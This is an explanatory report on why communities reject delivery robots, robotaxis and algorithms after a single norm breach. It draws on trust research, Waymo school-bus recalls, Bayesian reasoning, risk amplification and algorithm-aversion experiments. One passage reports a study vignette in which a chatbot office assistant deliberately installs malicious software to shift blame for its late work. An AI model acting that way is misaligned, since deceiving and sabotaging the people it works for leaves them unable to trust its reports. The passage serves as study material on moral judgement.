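# Why communities reject robots and automated systems after a single norm breach

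## Errors, norm breaches and what it means for a community to reject a machine

Delivery robots, security robots, robotaxis and decision-making software work among people who never asked for them as well as among paying customers. A community can reject such a machine when customers drop the service, residents campaign against it or a city cancels a permit. According to one common account, a single event is enough to cause this, even after months of good performance, if people regard what the machine did as wrong and not as a mere malfunction. Psychologists, roboticists and sociologists have each studied parts of that account, mostly as research on trust.

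Suppose a delivery robot serves a suburb. On Monday it delivers a cold meal forty minutes late. On Tuesday it stops on a kerb ramp, the short slope between pavement and road, while a woman in a wheelchair is crossing the street, blocking her way off the road as the lights change. This example is hypothetical, but *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) cites real incidents of this kind.

Monday's delay is a performance error, a failure to do the task well that breaks no rule of conduct. The blocked ramp is a norm breach, which is conduct that breaks a rule people hold each other to. The robot may well have delivered Tuesday's meal on time, but a robot can complete its task and still breach a norm. *WSM-Aware HRI* (Zhang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a robot that enters a room despite a "Do Not Disturb" sign. It navigates successfully but violates the privacy of whoever is inside.

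Robotics researchers draw roughly the same distinction under different names. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) describes a scheme by Honig and Oron-Gilad that separates technical failures, such as broken hardware and software bugs, from interaction failures, which include social norm violations, human mistakes and ambiguous situations. *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI* (2023) summarises a scheme by Tian and Oviatt that separates performance failures from social failures and grades every failure on both functional and social severity. The two grades can differ widely. The blocked ramp, for example, would score close to zero on functional severity because the meal arrived.

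### When the class is in doubt

Suppose the robot stopped on the ramp because a sensor failed. An engineer would log a technical fault, but the woman in the road encountered a blocked ramp, and how she judges the event will depend on what she learns next. If the operator, meaning the company or public body that runs the robot and answers for it, shows that the fault was new and rare, she may come to see the event as an error with nasty consequences. If she learns that the operator had known of the fault for weeks and kept the fleet on the street, she has good reason to call it a breach and blame the operator.

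A car that breaks a traffic rule and hurts nobody is hard to classify for a different reason. Two observers can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether they show a software bug or reckless driving. In November 2026 the US road-safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles of the robotaxi company Waymo over their conduct around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo's earlier recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Judged by the rule, which exists to protect children crossing the road, the conduct was still serious.

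Whether a failure counts as one of competence or integrity depends on how it is explained, and the clearest demonstration comes from a study of people. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) showed 200 students a filmed job interview with an accountant accused of filing a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. Some students heard that she had not known the tax code well enough, a failure of competence, and others that she had understated the gains on purpose, a failure of integrity. The return was the same in both versions. The two categories overlap, however, because in a pilot with 71 other students, each accusation lowered ratings of both her competence and her integrity.

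People find it harder to see an innocent explanation when a machine breaks a norm. In *Perceived Agency Changes Performance and Moral Trust in Robots*, Frazier, McCurry and colleagues (2022) tested short videos of a humanoid robot breaking a norm either blatantly or by accident. In one pair, the robot either cut into a queue or joined what looked like a gap because the rest of the queue was out of sight round a corner. Viewers did not recognise the accidents as accidents. An operator therefore cannot count on passers-by to work out for themselves that a sensor failed.

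### Trust and its parts

Errors and breaches both matter because they can damage trust. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable" to another party's actions, expecting that the other will do something important to the one who trusts, regardless of whether anyone can monitor or control the other party. Kox (2025), in *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, applies this idea to people who make themselves vulnerable to a machine's decisions for some benefit, under uncertainty and risk. A customer who pays in advance for a meal risks some money and an evening, but a blind pedestrian who shares a narrow pavement with the robot risks much more.

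The definition excludes cooperation and predictability, which can both look like trust. People often cooperate with someone they distrust because they have no alternative or because a third party would punish misconduct. Someone can also be predictable without being trusted, like the boss in Mayer and colleagues' example who always punishes the bearer of bad news. The same would be true of a robot that blocked the same ramp every day at noon.

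In this model, people's willingness to trust depends partly on temperament, since some people trust more readily than others. The rest depends on three beliefs about the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a robot may be good at finding addresses but bad at moving through crowds. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit. Integrity is holding to principles that person finds acceptable, so a company that consistently pursued profit at all costs would lack it. The three can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust.

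Benevolence and integrity are odd words to apply to a machine. In *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) draw on the philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between disappointment and betrayal. On this view, betrayal requires self-interest and an intention to harm. A robot has neither, so it can disappoint people but not betray them, and what people place in it is closer to reliance than to trust. Kox reports a similar objection but keeps the vocabulary, arguing that people attribute motives to machines anyway and that a system's choices embody its developers' values. Wacquez and colleagues accept that people project normative expectations onto robots and can react to a robot's violation much as they would to a person's. They add that robotics research has almost entirely neglected trust in the institutions that build and deploy robots.

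The objection seems to apply to the robot on the ramp but not to its operator, which has interests and can lie. The simpler division now common in robotics, between performance trust and moral trust, therefore remains usable. Performance trust is the expectation that a system is able and reliable. Moral trust is the expectation that the system, or the organisation behind it, is honest and takes other people's interests into account.

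Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, describe how they built a questionnaire to measure trust in robots. They started with 62 words and phrases about trustworthiness and expected to find two dimensions, but the ratings suggested four. In a later study, 92 people sorted 41 terms into groups of their own choosing, and a fifth dimension, benevolence, appeared. The current version has twenty items, which *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists in full.

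| Type of trust | Subscale | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Reliable | reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent |
| Performance | Competent | competent, skilled, capable, meticulous |
| Moral | Ethical | ethical, principled, moral, has integrity |
| Moral | Transparent | transparent, genuine, sincere, candid |
| Moral | Benevolent | benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill |

Respondents rate the robot on each item, typically from 0 to 7, or tick "Does Not Fit". They tick that box more often for simple robots, especially on the moral items, which suggests some respondents share Baier's intuition.

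The subscales are less distinct in use than their definitions suggest. Malle and Ullman report that correlations between them often exceed 0.50, and that statistical analysis of ratings typically finds two factors, not five. Even those two are not independent. Frazier and colleagues found that a robot that flouted the norms of queues and lifts scored lower on average than one that followed them, on both moral trust (3.25 against 5.07) and performance trust (4.61 against 5.71). *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) reports a cleaner separation, in which a robot's misconduct significantly lowered moral trust but did not significantly change performance trust. However, technical problems spoiled ten of its 24 sessions, and the remaining fourteen participants are too few to settle much.

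The questionnaire also doesn't match the definition of trust. Its twenty items record beliefs about a robot's character and competence, whereas Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to act on such beliefs. Kim and colleagues measured beliefs and willingness separately. They used short scales for perceived competence and integrity, and also asked whether participants would take a risk on the accountant, hire her and give her responsibility.

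### Users, bystanders and three forms of rejection

The customer with the cold noodles is a user, while the woman in the road is a bystander, someone who did not choose to use the machine but is affected by it in a shared place. Most research concerns users, although a delivery or cleaning robot may meet far more bystanders, who get none of the benefit. Some bystanders also face hazards that the robot's designers may not have considered. For example, participants in *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022), a study of people with visual impairments, worried that their guide dogs had no training for delivery robots.

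The standard definition of trust, a willingness to be vulnerable, fits bystanders awkwardly because nobody asked whether they were willing. For them, researchers use "existence acceptance", meaning passive approval of the robot's presence. Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, measured it in 345 people in Germany and Japan with one question, "Would you accept autonomous cleaning robots in your city?", on a seven-point scale. The averages were 5.74 in Germany and 5.44 in Japan. In both countries, trust and favourable social norms towards public robots had the largest positive estimated effects on the answer, so trust appears to matter even to people who will never operate the robot. But participants answered after seeing a single still picture and a short description of a robot at work, not after encountering one in person.

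Rejection here means one of three things. Individuals avoid the system, as when a customer deletes a delivery robot's app or a woman in a wheelchair takes another route. People organise against it, through petitions, protests or a disability group's complaint to the council. Or an authority or host withdraws permission, as when a city revokes a licence or a university removes the robots from its campus. These can occur separately. Orders may rise while a campaign gathers signatures, and an official may cancel a permit when hardly anyone has complained. Distrust alone does not count as rejection, since a person who distrusts the robot may go on ordering from it because the alternative is more expensive.

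A laboratory trust score averages individuals' opinions, often collected minutes after an event that an experimenter scripted, whereas a community decides through meetings, elections, regulators and landlords, where a few people with a serious grievance can outweigh many who are mildly content. Scores also don't reliably predict what individuals will do. According to Rezaei Khavas (2021), in *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, people report more trust in a robot in artificial situations than they would show if they had something to lose. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) adds that the makers of the twenty-item questionnaire validated it on people who read descriptions of robots online, so it may not work reliably in real encounters. Similarly, Wind Energy The Facts notes that a generally positive attitude to wind power does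 not necessarily lead to local acceptance of a wind project.

### The two claims

The idea that a machine can lose a community's acceptance overnight combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. One is that a single event can lead people to avoid the machine, organise against it or withdraw its permit when they would not otherwise have done so. This claim is false in any case where the event only gave existing opponents an opportunity to act.

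The other claim is that norm breaches damage acceptance more than performance errors that do equal harm. A fair test could use two robots that each keep a woman stuck in the road for two minutes, one because its battery is flat and the other because its operator has programmed it to wait on ramps. Comparing a late meal with a woman stranded in traffic would not test the claim, because anyone would mind the stranding more, whatever its cause. *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (Rezaei Khavas, Perkins and colleagues, 2021) proposed such an experiment, using a search-and-rescue task with two robot failures of the same magnitude, one moral and one of performance.

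Case histories give the most direct evidence on whether a single event can lead a community to reject a machine, because they record protests, permits and dates, though they can leave unclear how much opposition had already built up. Surveys and usage figures help show whether the wider public also turned away. Experiments can establish that one failure lowers participants' ratings, and experiments on trust repair (whatever someone says or does to restore trust after a failure) indicate whether the drop lasts. Evidence comparing norm breaches with errors has to come almost entirely from experiments, because nobody on a real street controls how much harm accompanies each kind of failure.

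## Why one bad event could outweigh many good ones

Psychologists and risk researchers have proposed several reasons a single bad event might outweigh a long good record. Some apply to any failure and others only to norm breaches, so they imply different reactions to the cold meal and the blocked ramp.

The broadest explanation is the asymmetry principle, which holds that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) argues that conflicts over risk come from distrust, not from public ignorance or irrationality. In Slovic's research on nuclear energy, bad events affected people's self-reported trust much more than good ones did. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) found the same pattern in a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food.

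If the principle holds for robots, one blocked ramp reduces trust more than one well-handled crossing increases it. The principle doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure, so one cold meal should also reduce trust more than one hot meal increases it. It also describes a pattern without explaining it, and the pattern has exceptions. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which people's existing trust mattered as well as whether the news was good or bad. A trusted operator may therefore survive an event that a distrusted one would not. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, around forty people unexpectedly reported less trust in a robot after a run of error-free trials and more after it had failed.

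Large drops in trust after single failures need not add up to a lasting loss. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Kalluri (2026) simulated teams in which each failure lowered trust more than each success raised it, yet total losses stayed below total gains as long as trust repair continued. This is weak evidence because the outcome depends on the program's repair rules, and the paper gives two different sizes for the meta-analysis it uses as a benchmark.

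### Character and skill

In 1979 the psychologists Reeder and Brewer offered an explanation that separates errors from breaches. A good pianist sometimes plays badly, but a beginner can't play a difficult sonata well by accident, so listeners learn little about skill from one bad performance and a lot from one brilliant one. The reverse is true of honesty. Dishonest people behave honestly much of the time, often because it suits them, but people expect an honest person not to steal at all. People therefore learn much more about someone's honesty from one theft than from one honest act.

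Even an operator that disregards pedestrians will look considerate on most days, so one deliberate obstruction may reveal more about its character than a hundred polite crossings. If this explanation is right, a breach should damage moral trust more than an equally harmful error damages performance trust. Laboratory tests that held harm constant and found equal damage would count against it. The explanation also implies that one impressive feat, such as a delivery through a snowstorm, could rescue a reputation for skill, but no single kind act could rescue a reputation for honesty.

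One bad event may not outweigh many good ones when the misconduct is minor. *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* found that people expect a moderately fair person to be unfair now and then. On this view, a robot that edges into a queue might do little damage to its operator's reputation, while hiding evidence from a regulator might do a great deal.

Reeder and Brewer wrote about people, but observers seem willing to judge software in the same way. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) gave 720 people a story about an office assistant, either a human or a chatbot. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software so it could blame the damage for its late work. That one act made readers think the assistant was more likely to behave immorally in future, whether it was a human or a chatbot. However, these readers knew the assistant's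 intention, while people on the pavement don't know why the robot has stopped on the ramp.

### A worked calculation

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, gives an idea of how much more a breach could matter than an error. The numbers here are invented, but they help show which assumptions the result depends on.

Suppose a resident believes that delivery robots fail on about two trips in a thousand, and is as sure of this as if she had watched a thousand trips. Statisticians would write her belief as Beta(2, 998), which has an average of 2/1,000, or 0.20%. After one failure it becomes Beta(3, 998), with an average of 3/1,001, or 0.30%. Her estimated failure rate has risen by half, but she still expects about 997 trips in a thousand to go well.

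She also thinks there is a 5% chance that the operator is careless about pedestrians, so her starting odds are 1 to 19. A careless operator's robots will breach a norm in 20% of encounters, and a careful operator's in only 0.1%, through bad luck. A breach is therefore 200 times as likely if the operator is careless, so seeing one raises her odds to 200 to 19, a probability of about 91%. Each clean encounter then multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.999, or roughly 0.80, so it takes about 24 of them to bring the odds back to 1 to 19.

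Carelessness is harder to detect when it causes fewer breaches. If a careless operator's robots breach a norm in only 2% of encounters, one breach multiplies the odds that the operator is careless by 20, raising the probability to about 51%. But each clean encounter now multiplies those odds by about 0.98, so the resident needs about 156 of them to return to 5%.

| What the resident is judging | Belief before | Belief after one failure | Forecast for the next encounter, before and after | Clean encounters needed to undo it |
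|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robots' error rate | 0.20% | 0.30% | 0.20% → 0.30% | 499 |
| Whether the operator is careless, if careless means breaches in 20% of encounters | 5% | 91% | 1.1% → 18% | 24 |
| Whether the operator is careless, if careless means breaches in 2% of encounters | 5% | 51% | 0.20% → 1.1% | 156 |

The error rate and the 2% case make the fairest comparison, because in both the resident starts by expecting failure in about 0.2% of encounters. One error raises that forecast to 0.3%, while one breach raises it to 1.1%. The breach has a larger effect because she thinks error rates vary little but operators come in two very different kinds, so one breach can move her from one view of the operator to the other. Breaches aren't worse on every measure, though, because the small rise in the estimated error rate takes 499 clean trips to reverse.

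The order of events doesn't change the result, which is a problem for the idea that one breach cancels months of good service. In the 20% case, a resident who had already seen 24 clean encounters would put the chance of carelessness at about 0.03% before the breach and about 5% after it, the same as a newcomer's starting estimate. So a good record should protect an operator, provided that people have seen it and that the encounters tested the operator's conduct. A robot on an empty pavement provides no evidence of how it treats wheelchair users, and a bystander who never noticed the robots before has no clean encounters to count.

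The answer also depends on how often a careful operator's robots block ramps. If sensor faults cause them to do so in 2% of encounters, and a careless operator's robots do so in 20%, one blocked ramp raises the chance that the operator is careless from 5% to only 34%. Passers-by who can't imagine an innocent explanation will greatly underestimate that 2%.

### Expecting machines to be perfect

People may hold a similarly divided belief about competence. Dzindolet and colleagues called the tendency to see automation as infallible the "perfect automation schema." The first error shocks someone who thinks this way, and they may lose more trust in the machine than in a person who made the same mistake. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, later researchers split the schema into high expectations and an all-or-none belief that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work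 at all. Only the all-or-none belief significantly predicted how far trust fell after an error.

That finding fits the calculation. A person who expects a low failure rate needs to revise that estimate only slightly after a failure, but a person who sees machines as either sound or broken will react to an error much as the resident reacted to a breach. If the second view is common, errors alone could lead people to reject a machine, and the supposed special effect of norm breaches would be smaller.

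If people expect automation to be perfect, they should be less forgiving of machines than of humans, but the evidence is mixed. Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments with erring algorithms support this prediction. *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2023) reports contrary results from an online experiment. Participants did a simulated medical X-ray task with advice that they were told came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The advice was perfect at first, then flawed, then perfect again. Participants trusted the expert most, the AI less and the novice least, so they hardly regarded the AI as infallible. They forgave all three to the same degree.

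The type of mistake may matter more than the number. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reproduces the abstract of a study in which people assumed that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI, and then read too much into AI failures at tasks humans find easy. Most drivers can spot a stopped school bus, so they may conclude that a robotaxi that drives past one cannot drive, however well it handles other traffic.

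### One fault, a whole fleet

If one robotaxi passes a stopped school bus, others may do the same because they run the same software. People don't usually draw that conclusion about other drivers when a human does it. In October 2025, a media report about one Waymo car in Atlanta prompted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, to investigate the company's entire fifth-generation driving system, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025).

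Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that December, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus and, in certain circumstances, set off again before its lights stopped flashing or its stop arm folded back. An earlier recall covered 1,212 Waymo vehicles, an estimated 100% of which had the defect, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). In July 2026, Waymo recalled cars that might drive at speed into freeway construction zones, and it identified them by the software they were running, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

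It is therefore sound to infer from one car's behavior that the whole fleet has the same fault, and both the regulator and the company do so. But a fault present in every car may appear only in rare circumstances, so it doesn't follow that every car will misbehave often. Shared software also lets a company repair the whole fleet at once, whereas a bus company can't change all its drivers' habits that way. Waymo had already updated every affected car when it filed the school-bus recall, though bystanders still have to believe that the update worked.

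People also extend the inference to other systems that share only the label "algorithm". *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies, with 3,724 participants, on failures in government services. In one, participants read that either an algorithm or a person had cut a disabled Arkansas woman's weekly care from 56 hours to 32. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. The average was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. People who worked or had trained in technology showed a gap of about the same size on a similar question.

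These gaps are modest, and the researchers could remove them. Participants expected about as many errors from an algorithm as from a person when they were told that states used different contractors with very different algorithms. The gap also closed when a human made the final decision. This suggests that participants had assumed all algorithms were much alike, and it makes a general dislike of machines a less likely cause.

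Manoli and colleagues found a related pattern only when they asked about AIs or humans in general. One chatbot's misconduct lowered opinions of chatbot assistants no more than one human's misconduct lowered opinions of human assistants. In a second study, with 684 people and an assistant called Ezal, the misconduct lowered opinions of AIs in general but not of humans in general. One company's robot may therefore damage the reputation of a competitor's, even if the two share no code.

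### How the news of an event spreads

Most residents will hear about the blocked ramp from a neighbour, a local paper or a disability group, and will never see it themselves. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) calls such people and organisations amplification stations because they select, interpret and pass on information, and can make a risk seem larger or smaller. The paper predicts a stronger reaction when coverage is heavy, experts disagree in public, reports are dramatic and the subject has frightening associations.

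Risk researchers also argue that people react to what an event seems to foretell, which they call its signal value. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance because people think they understand trains. A small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause great concern if people take it as a sign that nobody is in control. Radiation from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident devastated the company that owned the plant and led to stricter regulation and more opposition to nuclear power. Delivery robots are also unfamiliar, so if this account is right, reactions to them should weaken as people get used to them.

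As with machines, a fault in one food product can hurt sales of others like it. After Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25%, and the French producers who had at first welcomed their Swiss rivals' trouble lost sales too.

It is hard to say what would refute the theory. It allows for attenuation as well as amplification, and Kasperson and colleagues cite indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as serious risks that arouse little public interest. They called their framework "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict particular reactions. The James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* adds that the framework's users have never settled whether the coverage or the risk itself gets amplified. There is some direct evidence that messages change as they spread. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe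 an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the perceived risk grew along the way. For robots, it would count against the theory if heavily reported incidents led to no more protests or lost permits than similar unreported ones.

A breach reported in the news is also weaker evidence than one a resident happens to see, because reporters cover the blocked ramp and ignore the thousands of clear ones. Suppose a careful operator's fleet has 3,000 encounters in a month, with a breach in 0.1% of them. The chance of at least one breach is about 95%. A report of one should therefore raise the resident's estimate that the operator is careless from 5% to only about 5.2%. If she treats the report as something she saw for herself on a random morning, her estimate will jump to 91%. To judge the operator fairly, she needs to know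 the number of breaches and the number of encounters.

Some reports deserve more weight than others. If a journalist finds that managers knew about a fault for weeks and kept the robots running, it hardly matters how many encounters the fleet had with people, because managers make few decisions of that kind and careful managers rarely choose to keep faulty robots running.

### Risks that people never agreed to

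Unlike a customer who accepts that the meal she orders may arrive cold, the woman in the road did not agree to any risk. Kasperson and colleagues say that public reactions to a risk depend partly on whether people take it voluntarily and how much influence they have over it. They add that the wider consequences of an accident often depend less on deaths and injuries than on whether people think institutions are controlling the risk properly, whether they can blame someone, and whether they regard the process as fair.

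One possible explanation is lack of consent. The event may anger people partly because it reminds them that somebody put the robots on their pavement without asking. If so, bystanders should react more strongly than customers to the same incident, and communities that agreed to a trial should react less strongly than those that had one imposed on them. Lack of consent would be a poor explanation if a robotaxi ran a red light and its riders were as angry as the pedestrians who saw it.

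People may direct their anger at someone other than the machine. Earlier studies that Longoni and colleagues review found less moral outrage at discrimination by algorithms than at discrimination by humans. Manoli and colleagues cite research in which people blamed service robots for mistakes less than they blamed the firms that deployed them. Other studies in their review, however, found that people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for accidents. Still, if people are angry because they did not consent, the operator and the city that issued the permit are the obvious targets.

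### Why the damage can last

In the calculation, it takes 24 encounters without a breach to repair the damage from one breach. A regular customer could have that many in a month. But if she deletes the app after the breach, she has no further encounters, and her opinion doesn't recover even if the breach was a fluke or the operator has since fixed the fault.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. People who overrate something keep using it and discover their mistake, while people who underrate it stay away and never find out. Both errors are equally easy to make, but only the first gets corrected, so opinions end up too negative on average, especially of new and risky things. This can happen even when people reason well and don't dislike novelty.

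Denrell's later paper, *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that the bias remains even when people choose the disliked option less often rather than avoiding it completely, and that most learners who follow Bayes' rule also end up underestimating that option. At one encounter a week, the 156 clean encounters in the 2% case would take three years.

The effect depends on the form of rejection. Bystanders who still share a pavement with the robots keep seeing how they behave, whether they want to or not, so their opinion should recover if the robots commit no further breaches. If it doesn't, anger or stigma is a better explanation than a lack of information. Once a city has withdrawn the permit, residents can learn nothing more from local experience, although they might still learn from reports from other cities.

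Trying the robots again also has a downside. Denrell and March point out that reacting more slowly to bad experiences protects good options from early rejection, but it also keeps people using bad ones for longer. If the operator really does disregard pedestrians, gathering more evidence exposes the woman in the wheelchair to further harm.

### Is rejection irrational?

Letting one bad event outweigh many good ones can be reasonable. A resident with little experience of the robots has good reason to change her mind sharply if she sees one do something that careful operators almost never allow. She has even better reason if she learns that the company hid evidence. She makes a mistake if she ignores the trouble-free encounters she has seen, treats one report from thousands of trips as typical, or blames another company whose robots run different software.

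What she should do depends on what she stands to gain or lose as well as on her belief about the operator. Suppose a customer would tolerate a 2% chance of a breach at each encounter in exchange for the deliveries. After one breach in the 2% case, she forecasts a 1.1% chance of another at each encounter, so she can sensibly keep ordering even though she now thinks the operator is more likely careless than not. A bystander who gets nothing from the robots has no reason to tolerate even the 0.2% chance she expected at the start, and might reasonably have opposed them before anything went wrong.

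Treating the public as Bayesian is also a simplification. Operators don't fall into two fixed types, because a company can replace its managers or software, which makes its old record, good or bad, a poorer guide. Encounters aren't independent either, since a robot that blocks the same ramp every noon may behave perfectly everywhere else. People who demand that a city revoke a permit may want to punish the operator, deter the next one or insist on their right to be asked, even if they believe the breach will never happen again.

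An average over all residents can hide a fault that affects only a few of them. If the robots' software handles wheelchairs badly, most people can walk past the robots a thousand times without trouble, while a woman who uses a wheelchair meets the fault every week. Her neighbours' trouble-free encounters are no evidence of how the robots will behave around her, so she and her neighbours can reason equally well from what they have seen and still disagree about whether the robots should stay.

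## Experiments on algorithms that make mistakes

Most experiments on how people react to a machine's errors use forecasting algorithms instead of robots. A forecast has a right answer, so researchers can measure how accurate an algorithm is and how much people lose by rejecting it. A wrong forecast also breaks no rule of conduct, so these experiments can test fairly cleanly whether performance errors alone turn people against a machine.

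### Watching a better forecaster err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known of these experiments and gave its name to the tendency to choose a human over an algorithm that performs better, particularly after seeing the algorithm err. Across five studies, 2,367 people made forecasts from real data. In three, people in a university laboratory played an admissions officer. They saw eight facts about a former MBA student, such as test scores and essay quality, and estimated how successful that student had been compared with classmates. In the other two, online participants saw five facts about a US state, such as its population rank and number of major airports, and guessed its rank among the 50 states by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information.

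In four of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned people to different amounts of experience. Some watched the model forecast and saw the right answer each time. Others made their own forecasts and got the same feedback. A third group did both, so they could compare their own errors with the model's, and a control group skipped this stage. The practice round covered 15 students or ten states. In the remaining study, everybody saw both forecasters.

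Each participant then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's. The human forecasts were the participant's own, except in the last study, where they came from an earlier participant. The usual bonus for the MBA task was $1 for each of ten forecasts that fell within five percentiles of the truth. The usual bonus for the airline task depended on one forecast and was $1 if it was perfect, with 15 cents taken off for each rank of error.

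The model was the better choice in every study. In the first MBA study, it would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Yet in all four studies that made the comparison, people who had seen the model forecast were less likely to choose it than people who had not. The table below compares people who saw both forecasters with people who never saw the model's results. The last column is approximate because its values were derived from the paper's test statistics.

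| Task | Human alternative | Participants | How much larger the humans' average error was | Drop in the share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students | Own forecasts | 361 | 15% | about 40 points |
| MBA students | Another participant's forecasts | 354 | 15% | about 24 points |
| Airline passengers, first study | Own forecasts | 410 | 97% | about 13 points |
| Airline passengers, larger repeat | Own forecasts | 1,036 | 90% | about 16 points |

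The drop was smaller where the model's advantage was larger, which fits the idea that people will tolerate mistakes from an algorithm if it is good enough. But the MBA and airline studies also differed in participants, settings and the number of paid forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues assume that people would accept an algorithm that was superior enough, and did not test how superior it would have to be.

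Across all five studies, 741 people saw both forecasters, and 610 of them could see that the model had been more accurate in the practice round. Even these 610 chose the model less often than people who knew nothing about its performance, although the difference was not statistically significant in the smaller airline study.

### Is it really the same mistake?

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's results. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own results, not a significant difference. The model's mistakes differed from the participants', but they were smaller on average,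 so if anything the comparison should have favoured the model.

On the other hand, people expected more of the model to begin with. In the larger airline study, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly and expected to get 17 right themselves. The true figures were 6 and 2. People who watched the model cut their estimate for it to 15, and people who saw their own results cut their estimate for themselves to 8. On this measure, at least, people learned as much from their own errors as from the model's, but the model was the only one they became less willing to rely on.

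People in that study who had watched both forecasters still thought the model was more accurate than they were. They estimated its average error at 6.5 ranks and their own at 8.3. They were right about themselves but overestimated the model's error, which averaged 4.4. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human. People seem willing to use an algorithm they have seen err only if they think it is clearly better than a human, but they will choose a human they think is about as good as the algorithm.

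The experiments show that a run of ordinary errors makes people more reluctant to use a superior algorithm, but they don't show that a single error is enough. Participants who watched the model rank ten states saw it miss most of them, usually by a few places. A sizeable share of people still chose the model after seeing it err.

### Before any mistakes

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that ordinary people tend to rely on algorithms from the start, which suggests that they don't dislike algorithms as such. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Some participants read that the figure came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants, and both descriptions were true.

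Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the advice. Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, hears 163 and settles on 152 has moved nine pounds out of a possible twenty, a weight of 0.45. On average, people gave the algorithm's advice that weight and gave advice from other participants 0.30. They also gave the algorithm more weight when they predicted the chart positions of pop songs (0.37 against 0.21) and, more surprisingly, when they predicted how attractive and funny one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment, and on average they wrongly expected people to give more weight to advice from other people.

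These findings conflict with algorithm aversion less than the names suggest. Nobody in Logg and colleagues' experiments had seen the algorithm make a mistake. In the earlier studies, participants who hadn't seen the model perform also either preferred it or were roughly indifferent. *Algorithm Aversion* is about what happens after people see an algorithm make mistakes but, as Logg and colleagues complain, other researchers often cite it as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general.

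Their experiments also separate a dislike of algorithms from a preference for one's own opinion. Using the airline task again, they asked people to stake a bonus on either an algorithm or a human before seeing any results. When the human was another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the human was themselves. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be ordinary overconfidence. Robots in public places mostly replace someone else's work rather than the customer's, so this would predict that diners accept them more readily than couriers do.

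In another experiment, 70 people who worked in US national security and 301 people from an online panel made forecasts about events such as Britain's departure from the European Union. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from people or an algorithm. When it came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the online panel's.

### After the mistakes

Other researchers have since tested the before-and-after pattern more directly. *Understanding algorithm aversion* reports an experiment in which people showed no general preference for human advice, but used automated advice significantly less after it had been bad, and this drop was larger than the one after bad human advice. In a later replication of the airline task, 67% of people who hadn't seen the model forecast chose it, compared with 47% of those who had seen both its results and their own. The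 figures in the original study were 54% and 42%. People in the replication started out more willing to use the algorithm, which left more room for a drop, but even after seeing the results they chose it slightly more often than people in the original study had.

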